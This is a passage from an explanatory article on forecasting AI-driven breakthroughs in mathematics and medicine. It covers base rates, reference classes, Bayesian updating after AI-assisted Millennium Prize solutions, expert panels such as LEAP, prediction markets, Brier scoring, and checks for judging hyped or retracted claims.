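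Their paper responded to a 2010 forecast in *New Scientist*, which gave P versus NP about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. That forecast used only 18 problems, all of them solved, and so left out the unsolved problems that survival analysis is meant to account for. Hisano and Sornette got 41% from their own model. A steady 1% chance a year gives the same figure for the whole period from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But by 2012 the problem had already lasted 41 years, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. Growth in the number of mathematicians, which they also mention, would raise that somewhat.

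### The old rate and the results of 2026

In the 15 months to November 2026, two of the six open Millennium Prize Problems fell, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. At the old rate, the expected number of solutions was

6 × 1.25 × 0.0059 ≈ 0.044

which gives about a 4% chance of at least one solution and about a 0.1% chance of two or more.

How surprising this looks depends on the length of the window, and anyone choosing the window now already knows the result. Three of the seven problems have been solved in the 26 years since the Clay Institute announced its prizes. The old rate gives about a 7% chance of three or more, so that total is only mildly surprising. Two of the three were solved within eleven weeks of each other, both with AI, which is stronger evidence of a change.

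A Poisson model can compare the old rate with a higher one. If the expected number of events is μ, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

At the old rate, μ is 0.044 and the chance of exactly two solutions is about 0.09%. If the hazard had risen 50-fold, μ would be 2.2 and the chance would be about 27%. Two solutions are therefore about 280 times likelier under the higher rate. The Poisson formula is an approximation because it allows the same problem to be solved more than once. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about 410, so 280 is a conservative estimate.

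### Why prior belief still matters

To turn the ratio of 280 into a probability that the hazard rose, a forecaster has to multiply it by the odds they would have given before seeing the two solutions. Someone who had given a 50-fold rise a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, would now give it odds of 280 to 99, or a 74% chance.

There is also a problem with the number 50. Nobody predicted it in advance, and it fits so well because it makes the expected number of solutions close to two. The best-fitting multiplier is 45, so 50 is almost the most favourable choice available. Other multipliers do worse:

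| Rise in the hazard rate | How many times likelier two solutions become |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21 |
| 10-fold | 67 |
| 20-fold | 172 |
| 50-fold | 283 |
| 100-fold | 123 |
| 200-fold | 6 |

A forecaster who thought the rate might have risen, but had no idea by how much, could give these six multipliers equal weight. The average ratio is then 112, which is still strong evidence but leaves more room for doubt.

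| Earlier belief that the rate had risen | Belief now, if the multiplier is set at 50 | Belief now, averaging over the six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 10% |
| 1% | 74% | 53% |
| 10% | 97% | 93% |

By the end of August 2026, 10% would have been a low starting point. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* lists two earlier results from that year: the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture and the solution of a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In August, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had made ten more advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems. It also reported that many mathematicians saw a "phase transition" in what AI could do.

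The 9% success rate of OpenAI's cheap attempts in October gives a rough check that doesn't depend on the Millennium problems. If companies made three such attempts a year on each problem and the attempts were independent, the yearly chance for a typical problem on OpenAI's list would be 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%, which is over 40 times the old rate. This is probably too high, since the 9% includes partial progress and a model that fails once may well fail again for the same reason. A quarter of that chance would still be about ten times the old rate.

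### Choosing a reference class

The estimated chance that at least one of the four open Millennium problems will be solved within a year depends on the reference class. One reasonable class is all remembered conjectures, which gives about 2%. Another is the Millennium problems since September 2025. Two were solved in about 7.3 problem-years (one problem open for one year is one problem-year), a rate of about 0.27 a year for each problem. With four problems left, that rate gives about 67%.

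The first class has plenty of cases, but nearly all date from before AI could do research mathematics. The second matches present conditions but contains only two solutions. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the logician John Venn, who described this dilemma in the nineteenth century. Venn preferred a more specific class, but warned that making it too specific leaves too few statistics.

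The choice of reference class can also hide a conclusion that the forecaster had already reached. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that if this choice is subjective, an appeal to base rates may still be personal judgment. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a set of lecture notes on forecasting, gives the example of an article that put Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 election at 3% by comparing him with candidates who were good at getting media attention but "could never be president". The notes recommend using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many.

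*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses four reference classes to estimate the yearly chance that researchers would develop AGI. The classes include technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed society, and mathematical conjectures. These gave figures from below 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, with conjectures at about 1 in 170. Davidson thought the conjecture data were the best of the four but also the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settled on about 1 in 300, which he called highly subjective.

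### Problems that nobody has solved yet

Attempts to prevent Alzheimer's disease, generate fusion power and slow human ageing have no past successes, but a base rate of zero would be absurd. A traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1 / (N + 2) chance of success after N failures and no successes.

Hardy and Higgins proposed the amyloid hypothesis in 1992. If every year since then counts as a failed attempt to prevent Alzheimer's, N is 34, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 36 chance of success in the next year and a 22% chance within ten years. Davidson objects that the rule assumes a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, which is far too high for a hard problem. He replaces the 2 in the formula with a larger number, based on how hard the problem looked at the start. For an ambitious but feasible technology, his conservative estimate is 300 and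 his optimistic one is 50. These give about a 3% and an 11% chance of preventing Alzheimer's within ten years.

The three answers range from 3% to 22%, although all three are based on the same 34 years of failure. A few decades without success are weak evidence about a problem that might take centuries, so the answer depends mostly on the starting assumption.

### When a base rate stops applying

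Beck suggests asking whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. In his example, a forecaster early in the COVID pandemic could have noted that US inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, or in none of the previous 30. Either base rate would have made the surge that followed look unlikely, because those years included almost nothing like a global pandemic. Beck says he also relied too heavily on base rates. He still advises keeping the base rate when in doubt, because it reflects causes the forecaster may not have noticed.

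In mathematics, the amount of searching has changed. A yearly rate works only while the effort per year is fairly steady, and it isn't steady when about 10,000 agents can work on a problem for 88 hours. Davidson's estimates show how much the choice of unit matters. His central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he treated each calendar year as one attempt, 8% when he counted growth in researchers' work instead, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power.

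OpenAI's search also shows how unevenly this effort can be divided among problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems at the start of September. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The agents' failure to solve the other problems that week is therefore weak evidence that those problems are out of reach, and a different team solved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

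### How far to carry the change into medicine

Forecasters should not apply the 50-fold multiplier to disease, because progress there depends on the speed of experiments and trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could even make it harder to recruit patients for trials if it finds treatments that suit only narrow groups, since fewer people would be eligible for each trial.

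In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) modelled a 36-month laboratory project with 24 months of thinking and writing, nine months of laboratory work that machines could speed up, and three months of waiting for biological processes.

| What AI speeds up | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
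| Nothing | 36 months | – |
| Thinking, 100-fold | 12.2 months | 3-fold |
| Thinking, 100-fold, and laboratory work, 25-fold | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Eight senior biomedical researchers were asked whether speed-ups this large were plausible. Seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high, and seven thought the same about the figure for generating hypotheses. This is a small sample, and the mathematical results of 2026 have since weakened the case for doubting that AI can have good ideas, but they give much less reason to revise the doubts about experiments.

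*The Novelty Bottleneck (2026)* also puts the limit at about tenfold, but for nearly the opposite reason. It treats running experiments as routine work that AI can accelerate, and assumes that the 10% of research spent on insight must happen one step at a time. For drug development, Hebenstreit and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth, and even their model stops before human trials. If the 36-month project produced a drug that then needed the average 8.3 years of trials and review, the tenfold speed-up would shorten the whole process from 11.3 years to 8.6, making it only 1.3 times faster.

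The delay matters most for forecasts with near deadlines. As an invented example, suppose the chance of finding a first effective way to prevent some disease is 3% a year.

| Assumption | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| The rate stays at 3% a year | 26% |
| AI raises it fivefold from January 2027 | 78% |
| AI raises it fivefold, but only from 2035, after eight years of trials | 42% |

The forecast still rises by 16 percentage points, but that is less than a third of the gain from an immediate change. A forecast for 2050 should rise much more, because the higher rate would have applied for 16 years. Forecasts should also rise more if AI finds a use for an existing drug or if regulators accept more surrogate endpoints.

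Another reason for caution about the fivefold figure is that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, according to Tomašev and colleagues. AI has to offset that trend before it can produce a rise.

### A short procedure

1. **Choose two or three reference classes before calculating anything.** They should match the stage that the problem has reached. For a promising laboratory discovery, the 101 papers are a better class than drugs already in trials. A narrower class is better if it has enough cases. Teslo reports that 57.8% of all drugs in Phase III succeed, compared with 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs, so using the general figure for an osteoporosis drug would more than double its apparent chance of failure.
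2. **Compute a probability from each class.** The calculation should start from today and count only the time left, which is where the 41% for P versus NP went wrong.
3. **Adjust for named changes.** Each adjustment needs a cause, a size and a date from which it applies. "AI is improving quickly" is too vague, but "AI will halve the time needed to choose a candidate from 2027" can be put into the calculation and checked later.
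4. **State a range.** It should cover the results from any class or adjustment that a reasonable person might prefer, along with the evidence that would move the forecast up or down.

For the four open Millennium problems, the two classes gave 2% and 67% for at least one solution within a year. Someone who is 90% confident that the rate has changed would combine them as 0.9 × 67% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 60%. The estimate could be lower because the remaining problems may be harder than the two already solved, or higher because OpenAI has partial results on two of the four and stronger models are likely within the year. A range of 40% to 70% seems fair if "solved" means a proof that passes a Lean check. The chance that the Clay Institute will pay a prize for one of the four within that year is close to zero because it requires a two-year wait.

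## Expert panels, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Choosing a reference class and adjusting it for AI both take judgment, and one person's judgment can be badly off. Panels and prediction markets combine many people's forecasts, so some individual errors cancel out, but errors that most forecasters share remain. In 2025, for example, most forecasters expected the next famous mathematical problem to stay unsolved much longer than it did.

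### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier US government tournament on world events. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Mathematicians and medical researchers have no group of their own. About 1,400 members of the public also take part.

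For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, they give a middle estimate and usually a low and a high one. They also explain their reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. LEAP usually reports the median answer, which a few extreme forecasts can't move much. But the median alone doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

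### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by each of three dates. The answer is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. If people found it, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that it probably could not have been made without AI.

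The experts' figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The last column gives the forecast of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP.

| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts | Median expert | Highest quarter of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | 10% | – | 2% |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more | 40% |
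| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more | 80% |

Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. These experts also cited AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and noted that proofs can be checked.

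Experts with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought language models would need an entirely new design. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, or on the Clay Institute's rules for awarding a prize.

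OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 20 months after Hassabis spoke. His date was roughly right, and the reports had named the right problem, although a rival company solved it. The doubts about AI's mathematical ability proved wrong within about a year, though the argument from the rules may still hold.

### How Mayland reached his forecast

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says he starts by looking for "almost legalistic" details in a question. In this one, he noticed that people could disagree about what "substantially assist" means. He then read the Clay Institute's rules, which require a two-year wait between publication and a prize. A yes by the end of 2027 would therefore need a solution published by the end of 2025 and almost immediate approval after the wait, so he put the chance at 2%.

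He gave the base rate little weight. One problem had been solved since 2000, but most were much older than the prize, with an average age of about 100 years. He didn't know how well benchmark scores predicted performance on problems that need long, deep thought. He also noted that a task people find extremely hard may be fairly easy for a machine.

Mayland called Hassabis's remark "the biggest factor influencing my forecast". He had to decide whether it was a serious report from someone with inside knowledge or an executive's exaggeration, and he took it fairly seriously. Finally, he did a "pre-mortem", imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it, because DeepMind's systems were not going to get worse.

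His 40% forecast for 2030 was about twice both the experts' median and the superforecasters' median. He suspected that many of them had never seen the remark or had worried more about the rules.

### Why a proof may not count for years

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, must first publish the solution. Mathematicians must then examine it for at least two years and generally accept it. If the institute decides that the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, who report "within a reasonable time". Nobody can start the process by sending the institute a proof, and posting a Lean file does not start the two-year period.

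Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the two years would not end until September 2028. LEAP's question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as no, although Lean-checked proofs for two of the problems already exist. LEAP requires only a report that a solution has been found, not a prize, and the Clay Institute could in principle make such a report early. But under its rules the Institute does not respond to requests to recognise a solution, and in a December statement it defended the "unhurried nature" of the process.

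The question can resolve yes by the end of 2030 only if a journal publishes a solution by the end of 2028 and the committee finishes its work in the time left. The Navier–Stokes proof could meet that schedule. The Riemann proof has less chance, because someone must first write a version that referees can read. The Poincaré conjecture is the only case so far, and more than seven years passed between its solution and the prize.

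Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal has a 70% chance of publishing the Navier–Stokes proof by the end of 2028, and that if it does, the Clay Institute has a 50% chance of confirming the proof by the end of 2030. The chance of a yes is then 35%. In 2025, a panelist who gave a 40% chance of a published proof by 2028 and the same 50% chance of quick confirmation would have answered 20%. The median expert's 20% could therefore reflect doubts about AI, about the committee's speed, or both, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

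### Metaculus and Manifold

The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. If a share costs 31 and pays 100 when the answer is yes, the market's probability is about 31%. A trader who thinks this probability is too low can buy shares, which pushes the price up.

| Question | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP: AI solves a problem or substantially helps, by the end of 2030 | 20% | August–September 2025 |
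| Manifold: AI solves one before 2030 | 31% | July 2025 |
| Metaculus: AI working independently solves one before 2030 | 26.5% | June 2026 |
| Metaculus: AI solves whichever problem falls next | 38% | November 2025 |

These numbers aren't directly comparable because the questions differ. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires the AI to produce the whole argument without new mathematical ideas from people. It accepts a peer-reviewed paper, with no two-year wait. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires independence and a journal paper. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is mainly about who solves the next problem, not when.

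The Navier–Stokes proof could satisfy Manifold's rules as soon as a journal publishes it, because the people who coordinated the agents contributed no expertise in the subject. The Riemann proof probably couldn't satisfy those rules, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months, but it could still count for LEAP. So Manifold's question might resolve as yes in 2027, while LEAP's might stay open until 2030 and then resolve as no.

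The forecast dates were much too late. In November 2025, Metaculus users expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031 and the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. These dates were five and 33 years too late, respectively. Even in mid-November 2026, after the Navier–Stokes proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

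Few people had made these forecasts. Only 21 answered the Metaculus question that covered the Riemann hypothesis, and in June 2026 only 17 answered the one about independent AI. Less than three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median date for that second question was December 2035, six months later than it had been in November. In a group that small, a few people joining or changing their minds can move the median, so the change may mean very little.

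### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score for a forecast probability p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (an expert in LEAP's lowest quarter) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (LEAP's median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 26.5% (Metaculus, independent AI) | 0.54 | 0.07 |
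| 31% (Manifold) | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the true chance is q, a forecaster who answers p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Mayland's 40% has a better expected score than the median's 20% if the true chance is above 30%, the midpoint between them.

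If the answer for 2027 is no, Mayland will score 0.0004 on that question and the median expert 0.01. Mayland's lower, better score will be the result of reading the rules carefully, but someone who answered 2% because they thought AI could never do such mathematics would get the same score. LEAP's written reasons are worth keeping because readers can use them to tell such forecasts apart.

Comparing scores on different questions can also mislead. If Manifold's question resolves yes and LEAP's resolves no, Manifold will score 0.48 and LEAP's median expert 0.04. Lower scores are better, so the LEAP expert will look more accurate, even though Manifold's traders were closer to the truth about AI.

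### Forecasts for medicine and lifespan

In LEAP's question on drugs, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 5% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters said 45% for 2040, one of the few times they expected clearly more from AI than the experts did. As with zasocitinib, the answer depends on what counts as AI-discovered. Murphy and colleagues describe the question as covering drugs discovered with "AI methods available after 2022". If that excludes older methods, rentosertib would not count, because Insilico chose the drug's target in 2019.

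In June and July 2026, panelists made forecasts conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult new problems and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in days, weeks or months and produce cancer cures tailored to the patient. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median answers.

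| Measure | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The rapid forecast of 95 would add 16 years to American life expectancy over the next 77 years, somewhat more than the 13 or so gained between 1946 and 2023. The forecast gain is about 0.21 years per year, below the 0.3 that Olshansky and his colleagues call radical life extension. By the Gompertz formula, death rates at every age would have to fall by 74%, or nearly fourfold, to reach 95, and roughly 400-fold to reach 150. So even experts who assume AI far better than today's at research don't expect anything like Amodei's doubled lifespan this century. They may be right about how slowly medicine changes, or they may not have fully worked out what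 their assumption implies.

Many panelists doubted that new AI-discovered drugs would do much to reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Some thought AI could help more by reducing poverty.

AI does not necessarily cause these differences between scenarios. For example, rapid AI progress might be more likely in a peaceful, prosperous world, where fewer people would die of malaria anyway.

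### Combining the scenarios

Forecasts for three scenarios combine in the same way as the earlier forecast for cancer with and without powerful AI:

overall forecast = P(slow) × slow result + P(moderate) × moderate result + P(rapid) × rapid result

The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for medians like LEAP's. Suppose the moderate scenario leads to a life expectancy of 90 years and 1.1 million deaths. These figures are invented and lie roughly midway between those for the other two scenarios.

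| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Life expectancy in 2100 | Yearly deaths in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% | 89.8 years | 1.12 million |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 92.0 years | 0.86 million |

More than doubling the probability of rapid progress raises forecast life expectancy by only about two years, because the experts' forecasts for the different scenarios are fairly similar. The same change would raise the forecast far more for someone who expected rapid progress to bring a life expectancy of 150.

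### What LEAP's 23% meant

The percentages in the table's first row come from LEAP's first report, in November 2025. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The report described the results as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but panelists had not given probabilities for the scenarios.

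Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out why it matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would imply that she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Different assumptions about the panel would lead to a different probability.

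Some people misread the question, so nobody can correct the figures. One superforecaster admitted to this, and titotal suspects that many others misread it too. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists had to predict.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question, arguing that forecasts can be scored against the panel's vote in 2030, while people may never agree on how fast progress "really" was. It also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but proposed also asking people directly for the probability of each scenario. Those probabilities would be better weights for the formula above.

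Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. AI's mathematical work in 2026 has already gone beyond the slow scenario's description of research. A panelist in 2030 may therefore have to choose a single label for AI that exceeds the slow scenario in mathematics but falls short of it in robotics.

### How well people predicted 2025

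Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
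| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts' forecasts were too low for revenue, cybersecurity and computer use, and too high for software and public concern. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They gave 60% and 65% to two other increases in OpenAI's risk ratings, both of which happened. Their average Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time.

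Forecasters did better on benchmarks, which have regular scores and trends to extend. But even when they forecast a score correctly, it is harder to work out what that score means for research. They predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost exactly, but nobody could have inferred from a score of about 40% that a Millennium problem would be solved nine months later.

People inside AI companies expect much more from AI than outsiders do. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

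Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and gain financially if the company succeeds. LEAP found statistically significant differences in only 7.8% of its comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts, when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at the five leading companies it listed, so this doesn't show that staff at those companies make similar forecasts to other experts.

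LEAP's experts also forecast a broader milestone, AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date was 2050, assuming it happens this century. Someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and this milestone only in 2050 without contradiction, because a system can be excellent at one kind of research and poor at many ordinary jobs.

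### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. The institute reported in October 2025 that GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) scored 0.101. Superforecasters still led in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in that lead.

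In a LEAP survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Many of the superforecasters thought passing it would mean little. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and many of the questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where access to data helps more than judgment. Testing many systems also makes it more likely that at least one will beat the score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%.

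Metaculus runs a more direct contest. Between January and April 2026, its ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions about events in the following months. Metaculus combined each group's forecasts and calculated

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability that each group had given to what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25, which means that they had given the true outcome a probability about 1% lower than the professionals had. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the groups may have been equally good. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20, a probability about 18% lower. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The leading bots mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the remaining gap may have closed since.

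Forecasters do better in these contests by following the news, since the questions include how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Forecasting a cure 15 years ahead is a different task, and nobody will know for years who is better at it.

AI has shown some ability to predict the results of experiments. In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one real and one with the result changed. The models picked the real one about 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. Judging which projects are worth doing seems harder, as Claude Fable 5's weak score on the TASTE benchmark suggests.

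Clinical trials would be a good test of whether this ability extends to medicine. Researchers could have a model forecast the outcome of every Phase III trial now recruiting patients, publish the forecasts immediately and score them as results arrive.

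## How to judge a single claim

Panels and markets cover only a few of the claims that companies, universities and newspapers make about AI and science. Readers have to judge the rest themselves. Seven questions help, and readers can answer most of them without specialist training.

### What exactly is the claim, and by when?

Headlines often confuse a result with a more famous one that sounds similar. When Claude raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line to 67.2% in August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* told readers that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told the magazine that Claude's approach offered no path to the hypothesis. He was right about that approach, but Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis three months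 later by a different one, so the August result was not a sign that a proof was far away.

The claim also needs a deadline, which Altman's prediction about "the discovery of all of physics" lacked.

### Is the result new?

AI models are very good at finding forgotten papers, so people can mistake an old solution for a new one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. The website listed them as open only because Bloom didn't know about the papers.

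The people who ran the search knew they were looking for existing solutions. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed a problem that looked too easy to still be open, and asked ChatGPT whether anyone had solved it. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found solutions to nine more in the same way. Sellke correctly wrote that the problems were "listed as open", but Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which was false.

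Even experts can miss an old solution. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI models ten problems whose solutions they had not yet published. They had first checked that the models couldn't already produce the answers. A partial solution to one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who had contributed the problem.

A false claim is good evidence that the claimant was careless, but weak evidence about what AI will be able to do a year later. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took Weil's mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Eleven months later, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

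### Who checked it, and how?

On the day Alpöge released his Riemann proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival one by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written its 940 pages without AI, and Brian Conrad, whose judgement Vakil trusts, had been studying it for months. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) called it a "proposed proof" that was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish the proof before announcing it.

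About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. According to IANS (2026), he said Masullo would have to resolve these before mathematicians could accept the proof. Masullo may be able to do so. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, had a serious gap that he and Richard Taylor closed the following year. But by 21 November, readers had much better reason to trust the proof that nobody understood, because it had passed its Lean checks.

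If a claim rests on data, someone independent has to examine them. The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery, which a doctoral student posted in November 2024, described a company with over 1,000 researchers. Besides the 44% gain in new materials, it claimed that teams using AI filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, The Decoder reports. The paper was a preprint and had not passed peer review, but *Nature* and other publications covered it widely.

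In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that MIT has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the student had thanked in a footnote, said the same.

A writer at the Good Science Project had raised doubts months earlier, after reading the whole paper and its appendices. He asked, for example, whether a first-year student would have had time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand in several unfamiliar fields, a question that requires no knowledge of materials science.

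### How many attempts failed?

A company that succeeds once in ten attempts is much more likely to succeed next time than one that succeeds once in ten thousand. Announcements usually leave out the failures, but OpenAI said it tried about 4,000 problems for its October 2026 release. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems it reported on, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

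Some announced successes also turn out to be failures. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, according to Leech and colleagues. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

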